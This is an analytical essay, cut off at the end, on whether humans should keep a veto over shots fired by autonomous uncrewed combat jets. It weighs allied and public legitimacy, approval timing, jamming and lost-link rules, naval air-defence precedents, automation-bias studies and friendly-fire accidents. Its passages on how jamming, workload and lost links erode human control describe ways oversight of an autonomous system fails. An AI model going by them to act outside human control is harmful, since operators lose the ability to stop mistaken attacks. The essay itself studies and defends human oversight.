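Air University's *Left of 'Go'* (2026) quotes Wilsbach as saying that "the most effective airpower is combined airpower", meaning the air forces of several countries working together. An ally that objects to how an American jet fires can refuse to let it take off from the ally's bases or cross its airspace. The ally may also refuse to let its own pilots fly beside a jet that could mistake them for the enemy.

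The idea that fighting alongside allies gives commanders a reason to keep the veto is an inference, and the allies' published rules only partly support it. According to The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO, in its principles, asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of this wording expressly requires a person to approve each shot. Still, requiring prior approval would be the easiest policy for an American commander to defend to a cautious ally, because it would satisfy the strictest reading of each standard.

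#### Public legitimacy

On 28 May 2026, Vice President JD Vance told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines" if war was to live up to the values of their ancestors. Military Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (2026) reports that he also endorsed Pope Leo XIV's view that people must not hand their most important moral decisions to technology. According to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*, he meant that military personnel must have the final say on targeting.

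Vance's speech does not bind the Pentagon, and the NSPM-11 memorandum that President Trump signed eight days later did not make Vance's principle a rule.

Vance's speech is also weak evidence that the public would refuse to accept autonomous jets. He mentioned graduates elsewhere who had booed business leaders for praising AI, and called Americans' worries understandable, but those worries were about jobs, resources and social effects. But his moral argument doesn't depend on public opinion. He holds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it would choose correctly.

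Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that AI targeting can wear away moral restraint as technical processes replace moral reasoning. It disputes the usual reply to supporters of the veto, which is that an accurate machine might kill fewer civilians, so insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths. If the article is right, an "approve" button offers little protection, because a pilot who presses it all day may stop reasoning about the targets as well.

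### Are pilots protecting their own jobs?

Sceptics can point out that many of the people who want humans to keep control are pilots, whose careers depend on it. But when Kendall asked a group developing tactics for the new aircraft at Air Combat Command why there wasn't more resistance to them, a young fighter pilot replied, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives."

The story in Military Times comes from Kendall, who championed the programme, so it is not strong evidence of what pilots in general think. Even the pilot in the story, who welcomed uncrewed jets that would take risks in his place, might still object to jets that fire without his approval.

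An air force that mainly wanted to keep pilots in cockpits would do better to insist on crewed fighters than on a veto, because the person holding the veto does not have to be a fighter pilot. In the Australian test, an operator in a radar aircraft held it, and for the first American shot, a supervisor on the ground reportedly gave the order. Jackson thought that more autonomy might change a pilot's location but would leave the pilot "somewhere in the chain".

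Browne and colleagues deny that they want to preserve the status quo. They point out that officers and contractors whose careers depend on the success of autonomous aircraft have a reason to overstate what the software can do. Because people on both sides have something to gain, their claims need checking against evidence. The skeptical officers' complaint about the X-62A held up when the Air Force corrected its own account of the flight.

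### Which reasons would outlast better software?

An air force that keeps the veto only because its software is unreliable should expect to give it up once the software improves. Other reasons for the veto would remain, but some of them do not require a human to approve each shot. The table shows whether each reason would remain with better software and whether it requires approval of each shot.

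| Reason for the veto | If the software became much better | Are limits set in advance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful identification | Mostly lapses, except where no sensor has the evidence | Where only the enemy flies, but not in mixed traffic |
| Failure in new conditions | Mostly lapses | Often, if they keep the jet to conditions that testers have covered |
| Decoys | Weakens, but enemies would invent new ones | Only partly, since a decoy can imitate a permitted target |
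| Difficulty of testing | Weakens as test methods improve | Often, if engineers also freeze the software |
| Accountability | Remains | Yes, if a named commander understands and accepts the risk |
| Escalation | Remains | In open war perhaps, but not in a fast-changing crisis |
| Allies' consent | Remains for as long as allies demand a human decision | Depends on what each ally demands |
| Moral objection to machines deciding to kill | Remains | Not if each death needs its own human decision |

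Kendall's own statements show how the two kinds of reason come apart. In July 2026, after he had left office, he argued that machines can outperform human operators in some situations. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, took the headline from his remarks. That position answers a worry about quality, since it makes little sense to have the worse judge overrule the better one. It does not tell anybody whom to hold responsible when the better judge makes a mistake. (Kendall had also said in December 2023 that a human in the loop would be too slow to win.)

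Lieutenant General David Deptula, a retired officer who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew the line between AI that supports the "kill chain" and AI that controls it. He told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether "commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Because he included commanders, he might accept limits that they set before take-off, but someone who shares Vance's objection and thinks that a person must decide on each death would not.

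The risk of escalation is the strongest practical reason for having a human approve each shot, among the reasons that better software would not remove. A commander can accept responsibility for a whole patrol in advance, but cannot foresee that talks will begin while the jet is in the air. The veto helps only if the person who holds it hears the news before the jet fires.

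## Is there enough time, and a reliable enough link, to use it?

A pilot with a good reason to refuse a shot still has to see the request, judge it and get an answer to the jet in time. At long range, the pilot can usually do this for a few targets. There may not be enough time if several jets send requests at once or the fight is at close range. An enemy can also stop the answer from arriving by jamming the link.

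### How long one approval takes

Before a jet can receive approval, it has to send its data, a display has to show them, the pilot has to understand the situation and decide, and the answer has to get back to the jet.

The link adds very little delay if the two aircraft can communicate directly. Radio signals cross 100 kilometres in about a third of a millisecond, though encrypting and processing each message takes some extra time. Satellite links are slower. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the typical delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way. The lower figure is close to the physical minimum for satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, because a signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up and come down.

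Satellites in low orbit avoid most of that delay. NAVAIR's *US Navy General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station* describes a test in which Navy pilots in Maryland used them to control an MQ-20 flying from a site in California. Defense Mirror's *MQ 9 Surveillance Drone Upgraded with High Capacity Communication Capability* quotes an Air National Guard officer saying a new satellite link on the Reaper cuts the delay by a factor of ten. Thirtyacre took his range from a 2005 report, so one second each way is a cautious figure today.

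The pilot needs more time to assess a situation than the link needs to transmit data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that wrote to the armed services committees, argues in a 2026 policy paper that people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven seconds. The paper cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A pilot who has followed the situation for several minutes may need less time, and one dodging a missile may need more, so the range is only a rough guide to air combat.

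Public figures for the display and for the decision itself are hard to find, so the table uses assumptions for both.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jet's data reach the pilot | about 0 s | 1 s | Direct link; slow satellite link (Thirtyacre) |
| The display presents the request | 0.5 s | 1 s | Assumption |
| The pilot takes in the situation | 3 s | 7 s | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
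| The pilot decides and presses a button | 1 s | 2 s | Assumption |
| The answer reaches the jet | about 0 s | 1 s | Direct link; slow satellite link (Thirtyacre) |
| Total | 4.5 s | 12 s | |

In the slow case, the pilot accounts for 9 of the 12 seconds. A perfect link would save only 2, so a clearer display might help more than a faster radio. Both totals assume that the pilot is free to answer and doesn't need advice. Asking the crew of a radar aircraft for a second opinion could easily take longer than all the steps in the table combined.

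A one-second delay impairs performance much more when a person is steering the aircraft by hand. Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights while he varied the delay between their controls and the aircraft. He scored their positions from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind it). In fights that began at high speed, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by 0.406, which he thought would probably turn an even match into a defeat. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted or lost control of their speed.

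The software in a CCA does the steering, so a slow link delays the shot once rather than interfering with every turn. Paul Scharre used this argument to defend human approval in a 2016 passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, writing that a person who only authorises targets may not slow the weapon down much.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any particular aircraft. An uncrewed jet and an enemy fighter fly towards each other, and the distance between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. The jet detects the fighter at 80 kilometres and should launch its missile at 40. The time available is therefore

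40,000 m ÷ 600 m/s ≈ 67 seconds.

One 12-second approval leaves 55 seconds to spare. There would still be enough time if the software took 20 seconds to identify the fighter and the pilot then spent another 20 consulting someone.

Now suppose the pilot supervises four jets and each sends two requests at about the same moment. Eight requests at 12 seconds each take 96 seconds. After 67 seconds the pilot has answered five and is working on the sixth. By the time the last answer arrives, the target in question is only about 22 kilometres away and may already have fired.

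The pilot could save some time by starting on the next request while the previous answer is still on its way, but eight requests would still take 72 seconds of the pilot's attention. Approving several targets in one decision would help more. The Department of Defense's directive permits this for a particular flight of aircraft, so if the eight targets were flying in two formations, the pilot would have only two decisions to make. The risk is that one aircraft in the group is mislabeled.

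In general, the pilot can answer every request in time if

*n* × *r* × *t* ≤ *d* ÷ *v*

where *n* is the number of jets, *r* the number of requests from each, *t* the time for one approval, *d* the distance between detection and launch, and *v* the closing speed. Doubling the number of jets therefore does as much harm as doubling the closing speed. In the example, the eight requests would fit if the aircraft were closing at 300 metres a second, which would give the pilot 133 seconds. They would also fit if the pilot supervised two jets instead of four, because answering four requests takes 48 seconds.

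An air force can't choose how fast the enemy flies, but it can choose how many jets to give each pilot. In March 2023 the US Air Force planned on two for each fighter, according to Rosenberg (2024), in *AFA 2024*. By September 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, was describing three to five as the earlier idea and said that the service was "talking about bigger numbers than that now", as Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024) reported. With two requests from each jet, the example gives these results:

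| Jets per pilot | Requests | Time needed | Fits into 67 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48 s | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 72 s | Just misses |
| 4 | 8 | 96 s | No |
| 5 | 10 | 120 s | No |

In a close fight, there may be about 10 seconds between the moment a target appears and the last chance to shoot. An approval that takes 12 seconds comes too late. One that takes 4.5 seconds arrives in time, but approving a request from each of four jets in turn would take 18 seconds. The jet may also no longer be in a position to shoot when the answer arrives.

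The pilot can get around this by approving the enemy fighter as a target before the two aircraft begin to turn around each other, then letting the software choose when to fire. The pilot still decides whom to attack and gives up only the timing. This is safe as long as the software keeps track of which aircraft the pilot approved, which becomes harder when a friendly fighter joins the fight.

Approving each shot is therefore practical in a planned strike on a bridge or building, where there are usually minutes or hours to decide, and in long-range air combat where each supervisor has only a few targets. Against a large formation, it works only if the air force adds supervisors or lets them approve targets in groups. In a dogfight, a pilot can realistically approve the target but not each shot.

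Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that have to react immediately would be exempt. The group describes five seconds as close to the shortest time in which judgement is possible, and decisions made that fast may be poor. The rule would also need to specify when the five seconds start. If they start when a request appears on the screen, they could run out while the pilot is still dealing with the seven requests ahead of it.

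### How the link can fail

Kendall said in 2024 that armed CCAs would have to be "under tight control", which for him included line-of-sight communications. A line-of-sight link runs directly between two antennas, so a hill or the curve of the Earth can block it. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres can in principle communicate from about 800 kilometres apart. If one descends to 100 metres, the limit falls to about 450 kilometres, and weak transmitters shorten it further. A satellite link can reach much further, but it depends on the satellite and often on ground stations and cables, so an enemy has more places to attack.

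A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise, as both sides in Ukraine routinely do to each other's drones. The noise is stronger the closer the jammer is to the receiver. Suppose an uncrewed jet flies 150 kilometres ahead of the fighter that supervises it, and an enemy jammer is 50 kilometres further on. If all three transmit with equal power in all directions, the noise reaches the jet nine times as strongly as the pilot's orders do. At the fighter, 200 kilometres from the jammer, the jet's signal is still stronger than the noise. The pilot could then still see what the jet sees but be unable to approve or cancel anything. Directional antennas and radios that change frequency rapidly can overcome some jamming, but a jet flying ahead will generally be easier to cut off than its supervisor.

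A pilot may also stop transmitting to keep a stealthy fighter hidden. A narrow beam reduces the risk of detection but doesn't remove it. That risk makes it harder to design an autonomous jet that checks its link just before it fires, because both aircraft would have to transmit close to the enemy.

Browne and colleagues, the test pilots who doubt that autonomous combat aircraft will work, point out that the supervising pilot can be lost too. If one pilot supervises several jets from a fighter, an enemy who shoots down that fighter takes all of them out of the battle at once. Every extra jet makes the fighter a more valuable target. A second supervisor in a radar aircraft could take over, provided the jets accept that supervisor's orders and the enemy hasn't jammed the new link as well. Browne and colleagues say such remedies are understudied.

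They also describe a change in the US Air Force's thinking. In early 2023 its leaders wanted highly autonomous CCAs that could operate "untethered", because they expected the enemy to disrupt communications. About 18 months later, Kendall wanted people to supervise them from nearby. Browne and colleagues regard this as a forced retreat that gives up the main advantage of autonomy. But the change was necessary to keep the veto, because a person can approve or refuse a strike only while in contact with the jet.

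### What the jet does when nobody can reach it

A jet that loses its link has to follow a rule that its designers or commanders chose in advance, and that rule determines how much of the human veto is left.

| What the jet does | What remains of the veto | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire and stays in the area | All of it, because the jet needs a new approval to fire | An enemy may shoot the jet down without any return fire |
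| Holds fire and goes home | All of it | Jamming removes the jet from the battle |
| Finishes an attack that the pilot has approved | The pilot chose the target but can no longer cancel | The attack goes ahead even if the pilot discovers a mistake |
| Attacks permitted types of target in a patrol box | Only the limits that the commander set before take-off | Nobody can call off the attacks until the time runs out |

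Kendall said in 2024 that CCAs that lost communications would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight". The Air Force has not confirmed that this is still the rule. Designers could keep the jet in the fight longer by having it hold fire, climb or turn to find a signal, and go home only after several minutes without contact. While searching, it could still collect information with its sensors or draw enemy fire away from crewed aircraft.

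Finishing an approved attack is a reasonable compromise if the approval is recent. The Department of Defense's 2012 rule on lost communications did not forbid this, because it barred only attacks on targets that nobody had already selected. But much can change even in a short time. At the closing speed in the example, the two aircraft are 18 kilometres closer after 30 seconds.

The 2023 directive requires a weapon to stop or request more input only when it can't stay within the limits its commander intended. Losing the link does not by itself put a jet outside those limits, so a jet in a patrol box could keep attacking. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reads the clause as a ban on autonomous weapons that have no limits of time or geography, and the patrol box has both.

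Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to protect human control, concedes that jamming provides the strongest military case for letting a weapon act alone. The group says an autonomous aircraft can continue its mission where another would go "inert", but that the danger of a mistaken attack is also greatest during jamming, because nobody can step in. A jet that goes home when jammed may let an enemy bomber through. That risk is a better reason to let it keep fighting over the open sea than near an airline route.

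### Why navies gave up prior approval

Warship crews ran out of time to approve each shot long before air forces had to consider the problem. In American air defence, humans at first approved attacks. According to CNAS (2021), the SAGE computer system, which directed the defence of North America from the late 1950s, turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators then ordered an attack. Later SAGE could send updates directly to the weapons, and eventually the US military fielded weapons that could carry out every stage of an engagement themselves.

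The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past its other defences. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article published by the US Navy, describes a weapon for threats "seconds from impact" that responds automatically, faster than any human can react. According to National Security Journal, a Phalanx in the Red Sea destroyed a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of an American destroyer.

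A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers a mile in just over five seconds. Even the fast approval of 4.5 seconds would leave the gun less than a second to destroy it. The crew therefore switches on the automatic mode beforehand and can still switch it off. Being able to do so is useful mainly before an attack, for instance when a friendly aircraft is due to pass. National Security Journal reports that a Phalanx once opened fire on a friendly American jet.

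Aegis, the larger system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, deals with a different problem, which is having too many targets to approve one at a time. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that it dates from the Cold War, when the US Navy expected Soviet ships and bombers to fire large numbers of missiles at an aircraft carrier and its escorts almost at once. With a minute's warning, a crew could approve a shot at one missile but not at 30, so it would face the same problem as the pilot with eight requests, on a larger scale.

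Scharre notes that Aegis has several modes with different levels of autonomy. The crew can require a human order for each shot when there is time. Against a mass attack, they can switch to an automatic mode in which the system fires at whatever meets the crew's criteria unless somebody stops it.

### Is attacking an aircraft like stopping a missile?

Deveraux (2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, treats protection as a separate mission from attacking critical targets, and the naval examples show why this matters. If a Phalanx waits for approval, the incoming missile may kill sailors, whereas an air force whose uncrewed jet waits before attacking an enemy fighter may lose an opportunity or, in many cases at worst, an aircraft with nobody aboard. The jet can often turn away to gain time, which a ship can't do against a missile. The jet's target may also have a pilot inside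 or turn out to be an airliner.

A ship's crew is also on board with its weapon and can switch it off by hand, so jamming can't prevent them from stopping it. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes that the original exemption for supervised defensive weapons required people to be in the same place as the weapon, partly so they could shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so the supervisor of a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle may have only a radio link to it.

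The comparison with the Phalanx holds best when an enemy fires a missile at an uncrewed jet or at the crewed fighter beside it. The missile has nobody aboard, it may arrive within seconds, and the fighter's pilot could die while the jet waits for approval. The case for letting the jet shoot it down automatically is nearly as strong as it is for the Phalanx.

The case for letting the jet automatically shoot at the aircraft that launched the missile is much weaker. Destroying that aircraft will not reliably stop a missile already in flight, and the jet could evade the missile while waiting for a pilot to approve a return shot. But the Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons may also cover such a shot, since Scharre lists aircraft as an example of equipment these weapons may attack.

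## Does a person with a veto catch the machine's mistakes?

A pilot with enough time and a working link can still approve a bad shot or refuse a good one. People have made both mistakes, in experiments and in war. They have little chance of catching an error when they rely on the same faulty data as the machine. Most of the evidence comes from airliner cockpits, surveys and air defence crews, so it applies to uncrewed jets only by analogy.

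### A worked example

Suppose the software in a fleet of uncrewed jets proposes 1,000 shots over the course of a war, and 20 of them are wrong because the target is friendly or civilian. The supervising pilots review every proposal. They catch half of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuse 3% of the 980 valid ones. The jets then fire 10 wrong shots instead of 20, and the pilots block about 29 valid shots. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

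The pilots' vetoes raise the number of mistakes from 20 to 39, but the mistakes don't all do equal harm. The pilots block roughly three valid shots for every wrong one they stop, so the veto is worth having if a wrong shot does more than three times as much harm as a blocked valid one. Shooting down an airliner would easily do that much harm. Blocking a valid shot can also do serious harm, for instance if the target is a bomber on its way to a city, but often it only causes a delay, because the jet can ask again.

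In general, the veto reduces the total harm if

*h* > *f*(1 − *e*) ÷ (*c* × *e*)

where *h* is the harm of a wrong shot divided by the harm of a blocked one, *e* the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals the pilot catches, and *f* the share of valid proposals the pilot refuses. The result changes a good deal with the pilot's habits and the quality of the software:

| Pilot and software | Wrong shots fired | Valid shots blocked | Valid shots blocked per error caught |
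|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, 20 errors in 1,000 | 20 | 0 | n/a |
| Pilot catches 50%, refuses 3% | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| Hurried pilot catches 10%, refuses 0.5% | 18 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Wary pilot catches 80%, refuses 15% | 4 | 147 | 9 |
| Pilot catches 50%, refuses 3%, but the software makes only 2 errors | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The last row is awkward for defenders of the veto. If engineers cut the errors tenfold, pilots who behave as before would block 30 valid shots for each wrong one they prevent. The pilots might also become less watchful, because someone who has approved 499 good shots in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly followed automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

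### What airline pilots miss

Some experiments have tested how well airline pilots supervise automation. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automation could act on an instruction only if the pilot agreed, just as a weapon that requires prior approval can be used only if a person agrees.

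Every descent contained a conflict for the pilot to find. Sometimes the instruction contained incompatible goals. In other cases the instruction was sound, but the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so allowed an action they should have refused or stopped.

The pilots were particularly bad at catching faults in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss these faults when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed this partly on poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and partly on the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next.

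A pilot supervising an uncrewed jet could run into the same problem. If the pilot approves an attack on an enemy fighter, the software might chase the fighter across a border to get into position. The pilot would have judged the target correctly without foreseeing what the software would do to attack it. The experiment is good evidence that even experienced professionals can consent without understanding what they are consenting to. It is weaker evidence about misidentified targets, because 757 pilots don't have to decide whether another aircraft is hostile.

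*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred automation that needs their approval before it acts to automation that acts by itself. The most common reason was that giving approval kept them in control. When time was short, their workload was high, or the task was not critical, their preference shifted towards automation that can act unless they object. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

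Air combat combines high workload with short decision times, but a decision to kill is about as critical as a task can be, so the survey doesn't show which arrangement fighter pilots would choose. It does suggest that some of the pressure to relax prior approval could come from pilots themselves during the heaviest fighting.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, compared three ways for a person to supervise several simulated drones: manual control, prior approval, and a veto, where the drones acted unless the person objected. Prior approval had some performance advantages over the other two. That favours prior approval, although a laboratory task with a few drones is much calmer than an air battle.

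A supervisor with a veto must also decide when to use it. Stepping in early may interrupt a system that was about to do the right thing, but waiting for proof may leave it too late to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the "dilemma of management by exception". They explored it with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers working under the rules of a proposed system that would have let aircraft choose their own paths more freely. The dilemma is sharper when the system can fire a missile, because a supervisor who waits too long cannot undo the launch.

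### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In the worked example, it lowers the share of errors the pilot catches. The opposite failing, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In the example, it raises the share of valid shots the pilot blocks.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did this ten times, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each picture and some of the features partly or entirely hidden.

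In most rounds, respondents gave a first answer, then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. How readily they deferred to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background changed their answer 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Respondents' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

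If the pattern holds for pilots, a short introduction to AI might make them trust it more than they should. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. In practice, the respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most of them had good reason to take advice.

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform differently from the military personnel who would do this job. A later study by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Samotin casts doubt on that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%.

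The cadets were also less easily misled. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with about 18% for civilians. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The margins of error are wide, from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

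The study counts only the people who changed their answer to the wrong one, so it doesn't show that a trained person catches 92% of a machine's errors. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change answers and so was not counted. The cadets also studied each picture and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A pilot supervising an uncrewed jet is more likely to see the software's label first, and may never form an independent opinion.

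The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of good judgement. But the researchers had set the accuracy at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and the cadets were trusting a description. In a real air force such a description would usually be some guide to accuracy, but a pilot who relies on it will catch fewer errors whenever it is false or out of date.

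The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure can't be used to estimate how many valid shots a pilot would block, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

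West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suspect that this training helps, though they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were much more common. None of the cadets was deciding whether to kill anyone. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and those who completed it earned bonus credit worth 0.1% of the points in a course. The results are encouraging about training, but they are little evidence of how a frightened pilot would act in a fighter.

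### When crews fired at the wrong aircraft

Accidents in war show how people make these decisions when they are afraid and confused, conditions that surveys don't reproduce. In the main cases, people had the authority to hold fire and used it badly or not at all, but how much the machines contributed to the accidents varied widely.

#### The machine was right and the crew was wrong

In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. The ship's data also showed that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

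On the Vincennes, a person decided whether to fire, and that decision was wrong. Requiring human approval helps only if people are less likely to authorise a wrong shot than the machine is to propose one. The ship might not have fired if firing had required approval from both the crew and the software. The usual human veto doesn't work that way, because the software can't block a shot that a person has decided to take.

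#### The machine was wrong and the crew did not correct it

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries hit two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in separate incidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for identifying friendly aircraft, which should have distinguished the jets from incoming missiles.

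The software's mistakes came first, but people and organisations made them deadly. Crews followed established practice and left the system on its automatic settings, so a wrong label could lead to a launch unless someone had reason to doubt it. Patriot crews also defend against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to question a label. A supervisor would usually have longer when an uncrewed jet attacks an aircraft at long range, but could develop the same habit of accepting the label.

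#### The machine and the crew failed together

In the best-documented recent case, faults in equipment and faults in judgement reinforced each other. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser fired missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned from a mission. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected. The other passed within about two aircraft lengths of the second jet.

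The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The system that identifies friendly aircraft by a coded radio signal had also failed repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that Navy officials later said software faults in this system were not confined to the Gettysburg.

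The crew on duty did not know that the identification system was failing. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had tagged the two jets as "unknown". They also had less radar information than usual, because the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The crew concluded that the destroyed jet was a Houthi cruise missile.

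According to TWZ, the Navy's investigators concluded that even with the faulty equipment, the captain was wrong to fire, given the "totality of information available" to him. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team couldn't help him recover it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also cites too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

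Stopping the attack was no easier than refusing it. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain then took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute. A power to stop the attack would have helped little, even though the radio worked and the people in danger were asking for help.

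The most important detail for a supervised jet is that the crew did not know which of their instruments had failed. A pilot may see a symbol marked "unknown" and assume that the other aircraft failed to answer an identification query, when the equipment that sends the query is faulty. The pilot may also be the only person considering the shot, whereas the captain of a cruiser has a roomful of specialists.

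#### Cases that remain unclear

In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely, and US Central Command called it an "apparent friendly fire incident", according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. The case is evidence that such accidents still happen, but this early account does not establish whether people or software misidentified the jets.

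People can make the same mistake with little help from a machine. In September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding a site where Ukrainian pilots were training opened fire on what they took to be a drone. The Danish military first said that an airliner had passed about ten minutes before the shooting. Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri* describes a revised report in which the military conceded that the soldiers may have been firing as the airliner flew by at 2,800 metres.

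All of these cases came to light because somebody fired. A crew that correctly refuses a bad shot rarely prompts an investigation, so we can't use accidents to work out what share of errors people catch. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire on it. That would count as a success for human control if a crew member noticed the mistake, but the published accounts do not explain why the ship held its fire.

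### Too much to watch

A pilot supervising uncrewed jets must also fly their own fighter. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, warned that directing these drones must not overwhelm the pilot (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Four years later, the US Air Force was still working on the problem.

Lieutenant General Cropsey wants the choice of what to shoot to be largely intuitive. He told a conference in December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general, and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", Trevithick reported.

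Cropsey's model for the solution was the mobile phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. A simple display would help a busy pilot and could leave more attention for the decision itself. A phone's owner seldom needs to know whether one of its parts is giving false readings, but the Gettysburg's crew badly needed to know that about their identification system. A designer who removes details to make the decision easier could remove the one that would have led the pilot to refuse.

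Cropsey also wanted faster decisions, but added that speed must not become "reckless driving". Speeding up a pilot's decisions is a different aim from helping the pilot catch errors. The hurried pilot in the worked example would score very well on speed but let 18 of the 20 wrong shots through.

A pilot who could only veto would have fewer approvals to give but would still need to understand what the jets are doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise, using a model that includes the delays people cause. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation and having to work it out again. Including all the delays cut the predicted number by up to 67%.

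Even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, lost awareness reduced the operator's capacity by 36%. If a simple model predicted that one person could supervise ten jets this way, the corrected figure would be about six. The percentages come from particular simulated tasks, so we can't use them to determine how many CCAs a fighter pilot should supervise. The same problem should still affect fighter pilots, because they have to know what a jet is doing before deciding to stop it.

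### When the jet is right but surprising

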